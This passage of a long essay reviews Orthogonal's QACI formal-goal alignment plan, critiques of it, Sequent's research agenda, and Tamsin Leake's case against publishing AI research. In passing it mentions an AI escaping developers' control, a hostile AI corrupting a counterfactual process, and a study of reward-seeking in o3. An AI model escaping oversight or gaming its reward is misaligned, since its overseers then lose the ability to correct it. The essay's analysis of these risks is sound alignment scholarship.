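bits of information about what its designers want. The division reflects the need for backup plans, since most of the safe outcomes that designers could name will turn out to be unattainable. For illustration, suppose that identifying one safe outcome takes a terabyte, that the chance of attaining it is one in a million, and that *V*† is 0.5. The designers would have to supply half a million terabytes.

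The theorem does not apply directly to QACI. It assumes that the score the designers give the AI is independent of the environment once their true preferences are fixed, whereas QACI takes its utility function from a person in the environment. The formula can be short because the information stays in Cindy's head. But if Cindy wrote out an ordinary utility function, a gigabyte would be 500 million times too small on these figures, so Cindy would have to refer to further computations or find regularities in what people value. Finding regularities may be easier than the theorem implies, because its basic version assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of each other.

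Other critics worried about the counterfactuals. One asked whether the mathematics might be wrong, rather than just the AI's guesses about it. Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be "defined wrong" but would not be "under-defined", and pointed to continuing work on the definitions. That addresses vagueness, but a precise definition can still pick out the wrong world, and a superintelligence would pursue it just as faithfully. The critic suggested that the AI should remain uncertain about which kind of counterfactual to use, but Leake doubted that this was necessary. The critic's proposal seems safer, though somebody would have to formalise the uncertainty as well.

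Even correct counterfactuals could go badly. Millions of rounds into the process, Cindy might be hit by a truck, or someone in the imagined world might build a hostile AI that sends back its own answer. Leake suggested putting slightly different questions to a thousand Cindys and ignoring garbled replies. This works against accidents, because if each copy failed independently 1% of the time, only about ten of the thousand replies would be bad. Leake conceded that it does little against a hostile AI that can corrupt all the copies.

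### Objections to building the AI

A blunter criticism was that nobody knows how to give an AI an arbitrary utility function. One commenter on the Cindy story thought that deciding what to do with such a machine was not the difficult part, and that by the time anyone could build one, research on making AI accept correction would probably offer better options. Leake defended working on each half of the plan on the assumption that somebody will solve the other. This is a reasonable way to do research, and a goal that passed the oracle test would be a real advance on its own, but the plan would still be unusable without the other half. Orthogonal said little in public about that half because it considered a general method for maximising any goal too dangerous to publish.

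Critics also wanted a plan that worked at low capability first. The commenter who favoured raising capabilities gradually suggested trying QACI on easier problems. An Orthogonal researcher replied that the group had changed QACI to score actions instead of worlds, so a weaker system might produce something modest, such as a textbook or readable advice, without taking over the world.

This reply is only partly convincing. Scoring actions allows modest outputs, but even a weak system would have to estimate what a counterfactual person would say after an immense process of reflection, and the textbook would be only as good as that estimate. Leake and Persson justified the change differently, saying that a full utility function would restrict the AI's actions without any apparent benefit. Leake also still expected the single action to launch a more powerful AI.

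Marklund and colleagues gave the critics some mathematical support by proving that, under a mild condition, even a score containing very little information can improve on the random baseline if developers limit how hard the AI optimises it. If, contrary to Leake's view, a limited system could end the danger, developers would not need a goal that stayed safe under unlimited optimisation.

### Seeking confidence by other means

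Like Orthogonal, Sequent, a nonprofit that announced its founding in June 2026, is dissatisfied with methods that work without anyone knowing when they will fail. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, they want more confidence that it will be aligned. They plan to raise $100 million to $150 million initially, at least 140 times Orthogonal's known grants, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

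Sequent does not ask for a goal written in mathematics. Some of its researchers study how training shapes neural networks, the technology Leake wanted to replace. Others look for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough data and training time. One candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge supervise them.

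Such a guarantee, like eventual alignment, would ensure good results beyond some threshold. But Sequent's threshold is an amount of training, which developers can increase before they release a system, while Leake's is a level of capability, which the AI might reach only after it has escaped their control. If both guarantees held, Sequent's would therefore be safer to rely on. It would also cover the trained system's behaviour, whereas eventual alignment covers only the goal, and somebody else would still have to build an AI that pursues it.

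Sequent's guarantees will also have gaps. Proofs of this kind exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Sequent does not aim to produce one for them. It intends to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions, bring real training closer to those assumptions, and run experiments where the theory falls short. It expects that any of its research programmes could fail, and hopes that partial successes in one will fill gaps in another. It wants to draw on fields including agent foundations, some of whose ideas it hopes to apply to existing language models. Orthogonal's definitions could therefore be useful even if nobody builds the kind of AI they were meant for.

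## Capabilities research and what should be published

In Orthogonal's founding announcement, Leake promised "significant caution" about exfohazards, meaning information that does harm when it spreads. Orthogonal was concerned that publishing could speed up capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful whatever its goal. Leake pointed to a policy by Conjecture, an AI company that also works on alignment, for sharing information within the organisation. Posts for everyone else would be unlisted by default, so people could read them with the link but would not find them on a site's front page.

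Alignment researchers sometimes discover ways to make AI more capable, so Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to label every project secret, private or public. They may share a secret project only with specific individuals, a private one with selected groups, and a public one with anyone, using discretion. According to Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, staff should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should admit that they are following a policy that hides things and explain why.

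In *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, Leake made the broader claim that most methods for controlling what goes on inside current AI systems are "net harmful when published". Publishing them could plausibly do harm, because an account of how a network performs a task may also suggest how to make it perform better. But Leake gave no example and no estimate of the harm.

### The argument of May 2024

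A year later Leake argued for much stricter limits, this time in a personal post. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) calls practically every idea or finding about AI a potential exfohazard. Leake sees alignment as a race in which alignment researchers must learn to build an aligned superintelligence before capabilities researchers build any superintelligence, so a finding should be judged by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities.

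Leake thought that findings almost never pass the test for publication, because capabilities researchers are more numerous, have more money and face the easier task. They can also use most of the findings that alignment researchers can, because an aligned design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and an AI that is merely helpful will help anyone. Leake added that people who choose alignment may reason better on average and so need other people's ideas less. A commenter thought the opposite was more likely, because capabilities researchers can check whether a change reduces the model's error, whereas someone with a theory about how AI systems deceive people has no such check and depends more on criticism from colleagues.

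Leake rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing attention to it still helps people use it. Leake also rejected the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter, because a small harm is still a harm. The second argument holds when a contribution is known to be harmful overall. But most research helps both capabilities and alignment, and nobody can tell whether the net effect is good or bad without estimating the size of each effect.

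Leake asked people to post things that improve others' judgement or help capabilities researchers recognise what they are doing, and otherwise to post nothing about AI. Leake thought research belonged in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers, but acknowledged that no infrastructure for this existed and suggested people keep their findings to themselves for now. This would make alignment harder, but Leake preferred it to open publication because alignment needs more years of work in which each step depends on the last.

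The case for silence seemed more urgent because Leake believed that the leading AI companies were acting against everyone's interests, including their own. Their staff had already committed to the work, which made it easy for them to justify it or avoid thinking about it. Leake criticized OpenAI less for building its GPT models than for turning them into a widely available product and creating a public frenzy.

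Leake applied the same reasoning to tools. In its founding announcement, Orthogonal had said it wanted to do research that proponents of "cyborgism", the close pairing of human researchers with language models, would want to accelerate. In comments written by November 2024, Leake opposed making such tools broadly available, arguing that they would help people building dangerous AI more than people trying to prevent it. Even a harmless assistant, Leake wrote, is "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Leake agreed that the public would eventually learn how powerful these tools were, but thought a delay would give alignment researchers time.

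### Whether safety researchers' ideas help capabilities

Several commenters with machine learning experience thought Leake overestimated the effect a published idea can have. One pointed out that the field has far more ideas than anyone can try, so researchers ignore most of them unless strong experimental evidence supports them or a respected researcher endorses them. The valuable knowledge is which ideas work. Another noted that the history of deep learning is full of brilliant ideas that turned out to be useless, and of tricks that worked for reasons their inventors had misunderstood. A safety researcher who is too afraid to test an idea may keep overestimating its danger.

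These replies are persuasive about forum speculation but less so about tested results. The second commenter would also hesitate to publish a trick that experiments had shown to make training cheaper. That suggests a narrower rule than Leake's, one that would apply to demonstrated improvements but not to most discussion.

A third commenter argued that the post relied on an undefended premise, that existing alignment work does almost nothing for alignment. Anyone who believed this would have reason to stop the work altogether, not just stop publishing it. Leake had a case against prosaic alignment, but most of the people Leake hoped to persuade did not accept it. The study of reward-seeking in o3 is a good example of work they would not want to lose, and it also supports part of Leake's case.

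### What silence would gain and cost

One commenter estimated the trade-off by assuming that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, progress there would speed up by at most about 10%. The commenter compared this with a case in which safety researchers stop publishing and their own progress slows by 50%. With another estimate, of 300 safety researchers and at least 100,000 people in machine learning, the 10% figure would fall to about 0.3%.

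The commenter's two percentages measure different things, but Leake's idea of a race provides a way to compare them. Let *x* be the fraction by which published safety research speeds up capabilities, and *d* the fraction by which silence would slow safety research. If dangerous AI would take *T* years without that help, safety researchers who publish have *T*/(1 + *x*) years at full speed. Those who stay silent have *T* years at a speed of 1 − *d*. Silence lets them finish more work in time only if

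*d* < *x*/(1 + *x*).

If publishing would speed up capabilities research by 10%, silence is worthwhile only if it slows safety research by less than about 9%. If silence would halve the speed of safety research, it is worthwhile only if publishing would more than double the speed of capabilities research.

This calculation assumes that progress is proportional to effort and that only alignment research benefits from extra time. Leake would dispute the first assumption. If alignment depends on a long sequence of steps that colleagues cannot shorten, silence might slow it very little. The 50% figure was also a supposition. Still, *d* would have to be very small to justify silence, because safety researchers who are not trying to advance capabilities probably add much less than 10%.

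A calculation by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, allows for other benefits of delay. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023), a post that urged caution about publishing, quotes its three factors:

- *A* is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, which Christiano put at 1% or 10% depending on the definition.
- *B* is how much they accelerate capabilities, compared with working on capabilities directly. Christiano guessed 10%.
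- *C* is how bad a month's acceleration of capabilities is, relative to the good of a month's acceleration of safety research. Christiano guessed 10, because other useful preparations for AI also lose time.

The harm is *A* × *B* × *C* times the benefit. With the higher value of *A*, this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, so the harm cancels a tenth of the benefit. With the lower value, it cancels a hundredth. Even if these guesses made the higher result five times too low, safety research would still do more good than harm.

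However, an average can hide a few very harmful publications. The post that quotes Christiano recommends applying the factors to each publication separately. It predicts that a paper on agent foundations would attract proportionally more alignment researchers than one on turning a language model into an agent, but says reliable numbers are practically impossible to find.

### The dispute over human feedback

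Leake's critics asked for examples of safety research that had greatly advanced capabilities, and one commenter named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI developed it partly as a first step towards better alignment methods. The commenter said RLHF had let OpenAI turn "weird text predictors" into a generally useful product.

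Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He made a "wild" guess that this work and early language-model training at OpenAI had together sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He argued that other developers would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway, and that simpler methods such as imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that the work let researchers study the method's real failures instead of guessing at them.

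A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to it. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano answered that a GPT-3 model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than one trained on examples of good answers. He said ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released before the public had noticed how good language models had become.

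Christiano has the better argument about how RLHF affected the models themselves. The critic's more important point is that a method that adds little ability can still attract investment by making a product pleasant to use. Christiano replied that the public would have noticed the technology soon afterwards anyway, which makes it hard to attribute the $10 billion to one technique. Even if the critic is right, RLHF is a reason for care with research that makes AI easier to sell, but it gives little reason for similar care with research on, for example, how to detect deception.

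### Secrecy and the people who keep it

Some commenters worried more about how secrecy would affect thinking. One applied Yudkowsky's term "undignified" to Leake's proposal, arguing that a civilisation's best people cannot think well about a problem under "paranoid secrecy". Another warned that people who are afraid to say things become afraid to think them. A third asked how newcomers could establish themselves as researchers if they never published.

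There is some evidence of this drawback. *The Security Mindset* no longer has its author's strong support. The author had been too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous, and had lost progress by being determined never to advance capabilities at all. The author credited criticism from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who thought that newcomers "wildly overthink the harms of publishing" and that the resulting anxiety drives some of them away. A commenter who believed that the alignment field had seriously accelerated AI still agreed with Nanda about newcomers, but worried more about experienced researchers.

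Commenters also looked for precedents. In computer security, a movement called Antisec opposed publishing ways to exploit software flaws, but it had little lasting influence. Governments, however, have cooperated to withhold technical data that would make nuclear bombs easy to build. One participant thought a closer comparison was research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to learn how to stop them. Publishing such work makes sense when defenders can respond quickly, and the participant did not think AI safety researchers could do that yet.

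Keeping research within a trusted group is difficult. Commenters suggested encrypting posts for chosen readers, or recording who opens each post and freezing the accounts of people who read suspiciously many. Others pointed out that users lose their encryption keys and that a leaker can take screenshots. One commenter thought the problem had no general solution, because AI companies could infiltrate any community large enough to compete with them, and splitting the community into cells small enough to prevent leaks would make it too intellectually dull to solve alignment.

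In a more limited arrangement that already exists, a company shows evidence to chosen outsiders and withholds it from everyone else. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and summarised the results. Anthropic had requested no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR had seen some of the evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

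An arrangement like this would do little for Leake's purpose. Keeping evidence private may deny it to a company's competitors, but it does not slow the company, which can still use the evidence. It also leaves independent researchers with less evidence about how far AI is speeding up its own development. METR's access reduces this loss, because somebody outside the company has seen part of the evidence, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see themselves.

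### Publishing the goal but not the machine

Leake's replies to commenters were milder than the post's title. Leake said the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish, since many did so by default, and to suggest that they were overestimating the benefits. When asked what was safe to publish, Leake named research on what goal to give an AI, as opposed to how to make it pursue one. Leake's examples included decision theory, QACI and corrigibility (the study of AI that accepts correction). Leake cautioned that some of this might still backfire as RLHF had. Another commenter thought that even studying agency would contribute slightly to capabilities.

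The distinction separates the two parts of Orthogonal's own plan, the formal goal and the AI that maximises it. A formal goal such as QACI is of little use to anyone who cannot build such an AI. But the AI could be given any formal goal, so its owner could replace QACI with the balance of a bank account. In a personal list of unsolved problems, Leake had acknowledged that progress on making an AI maximise its goal could be an exfohazard. Such progress would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands than the interpretability findings Leake wanted people to withhold.

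Publishing the goal and keeping the machine secret is therefore a sensible policy during the research, but a difficulty arises once the design is ready. In 2023 Leake hoped that Orthogonal could then ask the large AI companies to merge and help. But in 2024 Leake wrote that OpenAI would use even interpretability findings to "work towards doom faster". If that is right, Orthogonal could not safely show OpenAI a machine that maximises whatever goal it is given.

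Orthogonal might ask the companies to commit before seeing the design, but they would have little reason to trust it. Researchers seldom accept an important idea without experiments, and a full test of this one might be fatal if the goal were wrong. If Leake is right that the heads of AI companies are making a mistake about their own survival, someone might persuade them of this, and they would then have a selfish reason to cooperate. But the merger would depend on persuading them first.

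Secrecy also makes errors in the design harder to find. Suppose the design contains a fatal flaw and each competent reader has an independent 5% chance of noticing it. Five readers together would have a 23% chance of finding the flaw, and fifty would have a 92% chance. Orthogonal's own policy would let it seek fifty readers for QACI but not for the machine.
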